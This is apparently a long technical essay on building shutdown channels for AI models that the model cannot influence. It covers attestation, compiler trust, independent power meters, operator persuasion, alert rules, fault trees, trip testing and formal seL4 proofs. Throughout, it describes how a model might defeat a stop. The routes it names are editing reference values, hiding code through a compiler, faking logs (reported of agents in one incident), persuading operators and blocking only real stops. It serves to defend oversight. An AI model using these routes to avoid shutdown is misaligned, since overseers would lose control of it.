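A valid report shows that a device with a genuine key loaded code matching the reference values. If the device also checks signatures, the report can show that the holder of a particular key approved the code. It does not show that the code does what its designers intended, which has to be proved separately. Before the 2025 fix, a BMC running AMI's genuine firmware could have passed attestation despite the flaw that let intruders bypass its login. TCG warns that even its extensively tested reference code for TPMs probably contains errors, some of which could be exploitable.

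Code can also change after the device has measured it. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a running program, the program may behave differently while the measurement in the register stays the same. Regenscheid's draft requires protected devices to shield their critical firmware from other software while it runs, but makes repeated checks during operation optional. Restarting a stop controller regularly would clear changes that exist only in its working memory and produce a new measurement. The developer would need either to have a second controller cover each restart or to accept a brief stop of the model.

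The value of a signature depends on who can use the key. Both the manufacturer and the chip's owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, so a model that gained access to the owner's signing system could not approve new firmware by itself. This protection is strongest when the owner's key is permanently recorded in the chip, because Caliptra then refuses firmware without that owner's signature. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file and includes it in its report, and the verifier has to check that the key is the right one. Neither signature helps if the tools that turned the source code into firmware were compromised.

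The key that signs the reports also needs protection. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains it can forge evidence, and that a factory that generates keys outside the device has to protect every copy. Caliptra lets a new owner give a chip a new identity by adding random data to it, so that someone who had stolen only the chip's factory secret could not work out the new key. The owner still has to register the new identity securely, because an impostor could try to register a false one.

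In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated some commercial attestation schemes. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. Caliptra's designers consider many physical attacks, but not those that involve opening the chip's package. A stop channel that relies on attestation therefore needs locked rooms with controlled access.

Attestation also can't reveal a connection that has no code to measure. If someone had wired a network contact in parallel with the stop button, as in the earlier circuit, the controller could still send a perfect report. Only an inspection of the wiring would reveal the contact.

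### Keeping the verifier out of reach

A model that can change the verifier can make altered code pass. It may also be able to do this without access to the verifier itself. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change the reference values or the rules for judging reports. In the three-stage example, adding the changed kernel's hash to the approved list would be enough. The controller would send an accurate report with a valid signature, and the verifier would accept the wrong kernel.

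Many companies have automated systems that build new versions of their programs. If such a system also published each new hash as a reference value, anyone who could change the source code before the build could get that change approved automatically. For a stop channel, people who do not depend on that system should approve the hashes and store them on a machine the model can't reach. They would also need to examine the code, since a hash doesn't show whether a program is harmful.

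If the verifier correctly rejects a report but sends the result to a dashboard that the model can edit, staff may see a pass. The verifier should therefore sign its results, and the relying party (the device or person that receives them) should have the verifier's public key from a trusted source. Birkholz and colleagues add that a relying party may want the verifier to undergo attestation too. This can expose a compromised verifier, but it requires another verifier to check the first, so at some point a person has to decide which machine to trust.

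A challenge and reply need communication in both directions, so they conflict with the one-way links described in the previous section. No nonce can reach a stop controller behind a data diode that only lets it send data. Birkholz and colleagues give an alternative in which the device signs the current time. The controller could then send a report every minute without receiving anything, but the verifier would depend on the controller's clock. If someone could set the clock ahead, the controller could sign reports in advance for later use. Many secure processors have no trustworthy clock of their own. A technician could instead carry a dedicated verifier to the controller, although that would create another crossing for an assessor to examine.

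Attestation reports may also help an attacker, because they reveal which firmware version a device is running and so which known flaws it may have. The developer should therefore keep the reports and the reference values away from the model. Like hiding the channel's design documents, this is only a secondary precaution.

### Proposals to halt AI through secure chips

Some researchers want to go beyond reporting and have secure hardware enforce a halt on the AI chip itself. In a typical design, as in the off-switch proposal described earlier, the chip runs only while it has a valid authorization, such as a license (a signed message with an expiry date). Attestation would let an inspector confirm that the chip was running the approved enforcement firmware. A block like Caliptra already provides signature checks and signed reports. The chip would also need a circuit that stops the computing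 and no other firmware could override.

License length determines how quickly such a halt could take effect. With weekly licenses, a chip that had just renewed could run for almost seven days after the authorities decided to stop it. One-minute licenses would stop it within a minute, but a licensing outage of just over a minute would stop every chip that depended on the service. A separate stop message, as in Forzani's design, would avoid this tradeoff but would not be fail-safe.

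Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, surveyed the measures that governments might need for a coordinated halt. The three, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, rated how ready each measure was:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting AI use at the datacenter level | High |
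| Inspecting datacenters periodically | High |
| Monitoring or restricting AI use through features built into chips | Low |
| Tracking chips' locations through their hardware | Low |
| Verifying that new chips contain the required features | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting AI use through software | Low |

"High" means that no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means that a measure has no working prototype and important parts of it are still undefined. Barnett and colleagues call these ratings preliminary. Forzani has since demonstrated a stop circuit on two small GPU designs in a 2026 thesis, so the rating for chip features may now be slightly too low. A full system would also need secure licensing, protected keys and large numbers of chips that contain the circuit.

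Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI system in an emergency would be relatively straightforward technically if it were confined to datacenters. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely to personal computers. On-chip halts might not help then, because older chips and ordinary computers would lack the feature.

Critics object that a halt mechanism creates a new point of attack, as NVIDIA has argued about kill switches in general. With licensing, an attacker who had the licensing key could also keep a dangerous model running after the authorities ordered a halt. An attacker without the key could still stop chips by blocking license renewals until their licenses expired. If all manufacturers used the same security block, a flaw in it could expose every brand of chip.

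Supporters could reply that part of this risk already exists, because someone with a manufacturer's firmware-signing key may be able to disable its chips with a harmful update. But that person would have to deliver the update to each machine, whereas a licensing service would be in regular contact with all of them. Requiring several organizations to sign each license would make it harder to keep a dangerous model running with one stolen key, but if every signature were required, an attack on any one of those organizations could stop every chip.

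A developer that wants to be able to stop its own model can avoid this risk by using a contactor instead. On-chip enforcement makes more sense for governments that need to halt chips in buildings they do not control.

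## Influence through code, data and the people in charge

Attestation can confirm that a stop controller runs approved code, and a contactor or data diode can keep the model's network traffic away from it. The model may still influence the channel in ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show if it wrote part of that code, supplies the readings that staff rely on, or advises the people who approve changes and give orders.

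### What a compiler can hide

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary code that a machine runs. An assessor who reads the source code of a stop program therefore relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, argued that no amount of reading can justify this trust. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built the argument in three steps:

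1. A program can produce an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material it carries.
2. A compiler can retain knowledge that has disappeared from its source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Once they have told the compiler that a certain symbol means character number 11, they can delete the number from the source. The binary still contains it and passes it on to later versions.
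3. A compiler can retain harmful behavior in the same way. Thompson altered one so that it weakened the Unix login program and passed the alteration on to new versions of itself. The source code of both programs looked clean.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson tried his compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Followed literally, that rule would exclude almost all software. The warning also applies beyond compilers, because any program that handles other programs could carry out the same attack.

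The checks described so far would not reveal such a change in a stop controller. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code, and attestation would pass because the approved hash came from the altered binary.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's partial answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler A, its claimed source code s, and the second compiler T. Let c(s, X) stand for the binary that results from compiling s with compiler X. The test goes as follows:

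1. Compile s with A and confirm that c(s, A) is identical to A. If it is not, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and the test can't proceed until someone finds out why.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T). B will usually differ from A as a file, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as A is supposed to.
3. Compile s with B. Since B should translate exactly as A does, c(s, B) should be identical to A.

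If the files match bit for bit, the source code accurately represents A. A takes no part in the last two steps, so nothing hidden in it can affect their result. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler gave the first public demonstration, checking a small compiler called tcc with the widely used gcc.

The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- T, the comparison program and the machines running the test contain nothing that would affect the result in the same way as the suspected code.
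- T gives the same meaning as A to every construct in s.
- Settings that affect the output are the same in the runs whose results the tester compares.
- The compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source. Any flaw in the source is also in the binary, and someone still has to find it by reading the source. The result applies only to the version tested, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

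AI makes the first assumption harder to defend. Wheeler argues that T can be trusted because an attacker would have to subvert the development of several unrelated compilers, but this argument is weaker if one model contributes code to all of them. Wheeler also suggests using a compiler much older than the suspect one, since its makers could hardly have planned for a program that did not yet exist. For a stop channel, a copy from before programmers began using AI would work well, if the channel's owner could show that the copy was authentic. An old compiler may not be able to compile modern code, so engineers might have to adapt it or write a simple new one. The compiler could be very slow, because speed doesn't matter in this test.

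Wheeler proposes that trusted organizations run the test and publish the hashes of matching source and binary files, so that not every developer has to run it. The organizations would not have to publish the source itself. A stop channel's verifier could use the published hashes as reference values.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. For OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported in January only that one researcher said AI wrote all of their code. These figures don't cover stop systems separately, so they don't show how much of any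 stop channel AI wrote, but they make it unsafe to assume that people wrote it.

Engineers at Google approve AI-generated code. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they take effect. Anthropic warns that human review will become a bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it. Two copies of a model are poor checks on each other because they may overlook the same mistake, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

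OpenAI expects models to soon drive most of its security work, including defense against other models. If a developer extended this practice to its shutdown channel, models would write, review and protect the channel meant to stop them. This could make the channel more resistant to ordinary bugs and outside attackers, but it would be much harder to show that the channel is independent of the model.

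### The cost of excluding AI from one component

A developer could keep AI out of the stop program and use it everywhere else. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much productivity the people writing that program would lose. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that the best available model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

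Suppose the stop program takes one engineer three months each year with AI's help. Without AI, it would take one to two engineer-years, an increase of at most 1.75 engineer-years. In a company with 1,000 engineers, that increase is less than 0.2% of their time. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

Losing AI review may be a bigger drawback than the extra labor, because a stop program without that review might contain more accidental faults. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The developer could let a model report suspected bugs but not write or approve fixes. Staff would not treat a clean report as evidence of safety, since the model could have missed or withheld a bug.

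The exclusion also has to cover everything the component depends on. Writing a short program by hand adds little independence if the program runs on a large operating system full of AI-written code. This favors a very small program on simple hardware, or a contactor with no program at all. An assessor would also want evidence of who wrote the code. A log of who submitted each change is not enough, because engineers can submit code that a model wrote. Having two people write the program on a machine without access to AI would be better evidence, though some developers may have trouble finding engineers who still write code by hand.

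### Measurements from outside the model's systems

An operator needs to know what a model is doing to decide whether to stop it, and afterward needs to know whether it has stopped. Much of this information comes from the model or from computers it uses. According to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a member of Congress, investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had faked records of their tool use and tried to alter logs. Operators at Natanz likewise saw normal readings while Stuxnet damaged their centrifuges.

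A model's written reasoning is also information that the model supplies. Research, including work at Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring also includes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. These rely less on what the model writes, but they are still software on the developer's computing systems, so an assessor couldn't count them as independent instruments.

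A power meter measures the current that processors draw when they compute, which software can't change by editing a record. A sensor around the supply cable responds to that current whatever the server reports. The reading is independent only if the model's systems do not run the meter, carry its signal, set its calibration or drive the display. A rack power strip that reports over the servers' management network is therefore not independent.

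The meter's position also affects whether it can detect servers that are still running. In the earlier example, about ten of 10,000 servers kept running after a power-off command. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the full load is 100 megawatts and those ten draw 100 kilowatts. If the meter at the site's main supply can be wrong by half a percent of full load, it can be off by 500 kilowatts, so it could not detect the ten servers even if cooling equipment added nothing to the reading. A meter on a rack of four servers would clearly show one still running, because that server draws a quarter of the rack's normal load.

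Power readings are therefore good evidence of whether a shutdown worked, but weak evidence of whether one is needed, because a model doing forbidden work can draw the same power as one doing its assigned task. Traffic records from an outside network provider would help more with that decision. If either source could trigger a shutdown automatically, a faulty sensor or an insider who tampered with it could cause a false alarm that stops the model. Using the readings to alert a person instead reduces this risk but relies more on that person's judgment.

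### What the persuasion study found

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the largest test so far of AI against expert human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward.

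In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not say which kind of partner each participant had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI persuaders moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversations did, and every group of people did worse:

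| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control, while professional canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence.

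AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered little, because participants mostly couldn't tell which partners had made false claims.

Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion from talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to a person was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

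### How far the results apply to operators

The study did not test trained operators, who are probably harder to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and changing their minds had no consequences for them. An operator knows that the other party is an AI, has a procedure to follow and may be personally responsible for the result. A 13-point shift in average agreement also doesn't mean that 13% of operators would reverse a shutdown decision.

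Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points. The effect fades over time, but that would help little in an emergency, when a decision takes minutes. Staff who work with a model every day also have far more contact with it than the participants did, and nobody has established whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect.

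The results therefore support the concern of Colgan and colleagues that a system could persuade officials not to act, but they don't show how likely that is. Limiting the model to short, slow messages reduced its influence by about four points but left it as persuasive as a coached debater. It would be safer to keep the model out of the discussion altogether once an alert begins, and to give operators instrument readings and a written rule instead.

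### OpenAI's 30-minute window

OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most severe alerts, when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so the model could run for about an hour after detection if both steps take the full 30 minutes.

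The rule's main strength is that uncertainty leads to a pause, so staff don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before they stop it. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, weeks before the company announced the rule, and evaluations continued both times.

A shorter window would give a model less time to do harm but cause more false trips. Suppose the system issues 100 severe alerts a year, of which 95 are false. If staff can clear 90% of the false ones within 30 minutes, they will pause the model unnecessarily nine or ten times a year. If a 10-minute window let them clear only half, they would pause it unnecessarily nearly 50 times. For very dangerous activity, 50 pauses may be worth it, especially if staff can resume the work without losing much.

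Staff could also make the opposite error and clear a real alert. OpenAI's automated investigators examine suspicious activity before people do, so staff may start from an AI-written explanation. An insider on one of the paged teams could also dismiss an alert deliberately. Requiring people from two teams to agree before clearing an alert would reduce both risks, but it would also cause more unnecessary pauses when one team is slow to respond.

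A written rule does not show that staff will follow it. OpenAI announced the window a month before the September escape, but during that escape the run continued for more than two hours after staff acknowledged the alert. An assessor should ask for records of the time between each severe alert and the pause that followed.

OpenAI hopes eventually to remove people from this step. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company has told two members of Congress about the work. Automatic shutdown would prevent a model from persuading an operator not to stop it, but every false alarm severe enough to activate the shutdown would cause a false trip.

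### One person to stop, two to restart

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon, each able to recognize an improper act by the other. The rule suits nuclear weapons because using one wrongly would be catastrophic, but with an emergency stop, the greater danger may be failing to use it.

Suppose each of two operators has a 10% chance of wrongly declining a necessary stop and a 1% chance of ordering an unjustified one. If they decide independently:

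| Rule | Necessary stop does not happen | Unjustified stop happens |
|---|---|---|
| Either operator can stop the model | 1% | About 2% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

Requiring both operators to agree nearly eliminates misuse by one insider, but it makes a missed emergency 19 times as likely. For most models, a better rule would let either operator stop the system but require two people to restart it, suspend the stop channel or change its code. A single insider could then interrupt the system but could not keep a dangerous model running. Where a wrongful stop could endanger patients or disable a power grid, the developer might let one person slow the model down but require two to shut it down fully.

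The 1% figure is too low if both operators get their information from the same model, because one misleading explanation could persuade them both. At least one operator should work from independent instruments and have no contact with the model during the alert. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so it already treats these as separate powers.

### Separate duties and conditions fixed in advance

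Many companies do not let the employee who approves a payment also send it. Under the same rule, the person who writes a stop channel's code would not approve it, and the manager of a training run would not decide alone whether an alert about that run is false. Insiders can defeat this separation by colluding. It also slows decisions, so it suits changes and restarts better than the stop itself.

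OpenAI separates duties when it decides whether to release a model. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now revising, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Fortune (2025) reports that a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, can halt a release it considers unsafe. Such a panel faces less deadline pressure than the team that built the model. But halting a release does not stop a model already running inside the company, and four people may take too long to convene in an emergency.

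OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if the company does not plan to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring requirement to all use of the model with tools.

Stop conditions could be set in advance, as they are at a rocket launch, where the safety crew sets the limits of a safe flight path before liftoff so that nobody has to debate them while the rocket is veering off course. A persuasive model or manager would then have less to argue about, because the only question left would be whether the condition has been met. Fixed conditions can still trigger unnecessary shutdowns if the limits are too strict, and they can miss a danger that nobody foresaw. An insider could also weaken them before an emergency,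 so changing a limit should require approval from someone outside the team that wants the change.

### The right to stop without permission

Operators need to be free to act when no written condition covers what they see. Many oil and construction companies let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops at a set point unless the leader fixes it first. Like OpenAI's window, this gives someone a limited time to prevent a stop, but any worker can trigger the countdown.

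If an AI developer let staff press the stop button without permission, a model would find it harder to prevent a stop by persuading one senior person. This would also cause more false trips and let any insider with access to the button interrupt the company's work. The developer could limit that harm by giving the button only to trained staff, logging each use and requiring an explanation afterward. If the developer punished honest mistakes, staff would probably start asking for permission again.

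## Testing and proving that no path exists

Staff who are free to press the stop button still need to know that it will work, whatever the model has done beforehand. An assessor can look for evidence in an inventory of the channel's dependencies, physical inspections, live tests, attempts to defeat the channel, and mathematical proofs. To judge how strongly each supports the claim, the assessor first needs an exact statement of it.

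### Independence as a claim about interventions

Suppose an operator has ordered a stop. Let C be the channel's response, such as whether the breaker opens within a second, and let M be everything the model does before and during the emergency. The channel is independent of the model if, for every possible course of action m:

P(C | do(M = m)) = P(C)

The do( ) notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone sets the model's behavior to m instead of only observing it. In words, the channel's response has the same probabilities whatever anyone makes the model do.

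Records of past behavior can't replace a test that intervenes on the system. If breakers stick more often in hot weather, and a datacenter runs less work on hot days, its records will link light workloads with failed trips even though the workload doesn't affect the breakers. Records also won't show that a model can block the trip if it has never done so.

The equation holds even for a breaker that has rusted shut, so the developer also has to show that the channel is reliable.

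An assessor can test the equation by choosing a behavior at random before each trip and comparing the results. A script or a human tester can carry out the behavior with the model's accounts and permissions, so the result doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do. But each m is a whole sequence of actions. With 100 possible commands at each of 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences, so experiments can sample only a tiny share of them. A future model might also find actions that no tester considered.

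### Inventories and fault trees

A dependency inventory lists everything the channel needs to work and everything that could change how it works. Staff can check the list of needs by disconnecting whatever the channel supposedly doesn't need and ordering a stop. This drill would probably have revealed that Rogers' management network depended on the core network it was meant to repair. It would not reveal a network contact wired in parallel with a stop button, because the stop works without that contact.

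A fault tree shows which combinations of events on the list would block a stop. The nuclear industry took up such risk calculations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the NRC published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). It became the leading source on the method, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA had largely stopped calculating risks after an early estimate of mission success came out unacceptably low, and resumed only after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An AI developer could be tempted to drop an unwelcome calculation in the same way.

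A fault tree starts from a top event, the failure that engineers want to prevent, and works back to basic events such as a broken part. An OR gate passes a failure on if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate passes it on only if all of them do. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event‐ and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together ensure the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any event from it leaves a set that no longer ensures the top event.

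In the earlier datacenter example, the operator could stop the model through the job scheduler or through a controller that opens a breaker, and both routes relied on one login server. Let S, L, K and B stand for failures of the scheduler, login server, controller and breaker. The top event T, in which the operator orders a stop and the model keeps running, requires both routes to fail. With + for "or" and · for "and":

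T = (S + L) · (K + B + L)

T = S·K + S·B + S·L + L·K + L·B + L·L

The last term is just L, because both appearances refer to the same event. The other terms that contain L add nothing, since L is enough by itself. That leaves:

T = L + S·K + S·B

The minimal cut sets are {L}, {S, K} and {S, B}. The login server, L, is a single point of failure because it forms a cut set by itself. ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets*, a software supplier's guide, warns that analysts often treat repeated appearances of one event as separate events. If the login server fails 1% of the time, that mistake gives 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which is 100 times too low.

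Once the controller has its own list of users, whose failure is U, the tree becomes:

T = (S + L) · (K + B + U)

Multiplying this out gives six minimal cut sets, each of which pairs an event from one route with an event from the other. To allow for an adversary, the assessor marks the events that the model could cause. If the model can reach the scheduler and the login server but not the controller, the controller's user list or the breaker, every cut set still contains an event that the model cannot cause.

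The model could nevertheless disable the scheduler route and wait for the breaker route to fail by chance. Suppose S and L each have a 1% chance of occurring by accident, and K, B and U each have a 0.1% chance. Both routes then fail together about 0.006% of the time. If the model has already disabled the scheduler route, a stop fails about 0.3% of the time, 50 times as often. The developer should quote the 0.3%, because it doesn't depend on what the model does to the scheduler route.

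A fault tree includes only the events that someone thought of. If the inventory omits a maintenance laptop, the tree will too, and the calculation will look just as precise.

### Inspecting the hardware

Physical inspection can find items missing from the inventory. An inspector compares the building with the drawings, traces each wire in the trip circuit and looks for unlisted devices. Numbered seals on the cabinets can show whether anyone has opened them since the inspection.

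Sampling works much better for accidental errors than for deliberate ones. Suppose a site has 2,000 breakers and an installer has miswired 20 of them. An inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 36% chance of missing all 20, and checking 280 lowers that to 5%. But if someone has tampered with a single breaker, the inspector must check 1,900 to have a 95% chance of finding it. At ten minutes each, checking all 2,000 would take one person about two months.

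### Live trips and the rule of three

A live test shows whether the whole trip works. Suppose each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trips all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean trips, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trips. The exact figure is 2,995, which is also the number of successes a launch operator would need to demonstrate a rocket destruct system's reliability by trials alone. A single failure in 300 trips would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

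One breaker tested monthly would take 25 years to complete 300 trips. A developer could instead test 25 identical breakers monthly for a year, but only if their failures are independent. If one controller trips all 25 together, the developer gets 300 tests of the breakers but only 12 of the controller, whose failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

The bound also assumes that real emergencies resemble the tests. They may not if, for instance, staff always test with the servers idle and the emergency comes at full load. A model that could block the channel might also create a difference deliberately, by leaving every test alone and interfering only with real stops. If it blocked 10% of real stops, the channel would fail in at least 10% of emergencies, even though 3,000 tests without a failure had put the failure rate below 0.1%.

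Unannounced tests at full load, with the shutdown order sent by the usual route, make it harder for a model to tell a test from an emergency. They also interrupt real work, so a developer will want fewer of them. The assessor can learn more from each test by having a script interfere with the channel in a randomly chosen half of them. An equal failure rate in both halves is evidence for the intervention claim, but only for the interference that the script attempted.

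### Trying to defeat the channel

In adversarial testing, people or AI agents receive the model's permissions and try to keep a job running after a stop order, and a single success disproves the claim of independence. Because the testers look for the actions most likely to succeed, they cover the dangerous values of m far better than random choice would.

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The assessor can measure the testers' skill by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system. If the testers find 18 of 20, they probably catch most weaknesses of that type. If they find only five, their failure to find any in the real channel is weak evidence that none exist. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so the measured success rate is probably too high.

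AI has made this kind of search much easier. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the software flaws its models have found. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings in a year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. A developer can use such models to examine its stop channel, but a model trying to block a shutdown could search just as easily. People and another company's model should also do some of the testing, since the controlled model could withhold what it finds.

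### Noninterference

A proof can cover every sequence of actions at once. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated the condition that computer scientists call noninterference. They described a system as a machine whose users give commands and receive outputs. Let out(w, u) be the output to user u after a sequence of commands w, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. In this simplified notation, group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′:

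out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

In words, what G does has no effect on what G′ observes. For a stop channel, G is the model and G′ is the breaker, which receives the signal to open. Suppose the model requests a login, the operator orders a stop, and the model edits a file. The breaker must receive the same signal as it would if the operator had ordered the stop and the model had issued no commands. This resembles the intervention claim, except that it compares each course of action with the model doing nothing.

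The definition suits deterministic systems best, and Purdue's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* say it may be too strict for some uses. A system can fail it by sending out a secret message scrambled with random data, even if nobody could recover the message. This strictness is less of a problem for a stop channel, because the model's commands have no legitimate reason to reach the breaker.

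A script that the model wrote but a technician runs is a more serious problem. Its commands count as the technician's, so they remain when the analyst purges the model's commands. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, finds that handling causes properly in such definitions is "very tricky" and requires treating programs as explicit inputs to the system. For a stop channel, the analyst would have to count the script as one of the model's actions.

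The operator needs special treatment too, because the model is allowed to influence the breaker only through the operator's decisions. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives the similar example of an encryption device, in which messages may cross from one side to the other only through approved components. Rushby says Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such cases was wrong, and argues that a central theorem in a later treatment was too. Given this history, Rushby had a computer check the replacement.

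Rushby also explains how a proof can cover sequences of any length. For the basic form of noninterference, the analyst defines which states of the machine look the same to the breaker and proves three things about single steps:

1. States that look the same to the breaker send it the same signal.
2. If two states look the same, they still look the same after any given command.
3. A command from the model never changes how the state looks to the breaker.

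With each further command, the breaker's view then remains independent of anything the model has done, so the result holds for any number of commands. With 100 possible commands, the analyst must reason about 100 kinds of step instead of 10⁴⁰ sequences.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Researchers have proved properties of this kind for a real program, seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A stop controller could use it to separate the program that receives network messages from the program that opens the breaker. The main proofs are:

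- Functional correctness, finished in 2009: the C code does exactly what its specification describes.
- Integrity, finished in 2011: a program can change only what its capabilities allow. A capability is a token that grants a specific right and that programs can't forge.
- Information flow: programs can't learn one another's contents except through permitted channels. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved a variant of noninterference for all 8,830 lines of C that the kernel then had.

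For a stop channel, integrity matters most. If the network program can read the breaker program's memory but has no capability to write to it, the theorem guarantees that nothing in that memory changes when the network program runs. Murray and colleagues also assumed that all the software running on the kernel is malicious, works together and is written with knowledge of the kernel's code and configuration.

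The information-flow proof took about 51 person-months and uncovered routes for information that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, when one program deleted its access to an object, the result depended on whether another program still had access, so the first could learn something about the second. The researchers excluded this route by restricting how users may configure the system, and the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer ignores that restriction.

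According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs also depend on the hardware being correct and free of tampering, and on the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They further assume that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or behave correctly. GPUs and fast network cards can write directly to memory, so the proofs would transfer more easily to a small dedicated controller than to an AI server. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the proofs apply only to configurations that use one processor core.

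Programs can sometimes infer secrets from how long an operation takes, and the information-flow proof doesn't exclude this. Sison (2026), who is working on proofs about timing, reports earlier tests in which some timing channels could not be closed on the x86 and Arm processors examined. These leaks don't affect the integrity theorem. A stop channel's program must also get enough processor time to act, and one version of seL4 can guarantee each program a share. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that this version now has a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V processors, and engineers are extending the proof to 64-bit Arm.

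The record since 2009 is strong evidence that the proofs work. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use. People have found defects in every category of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. A recent audit of the parts outside the proofs found more issues, some of which Anthropic reported. The seL4 Foundation fixed them in version 17.0.0. An assessor should therefore spend most of their time on what the proofs leave out.

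### When an AI writes the proof

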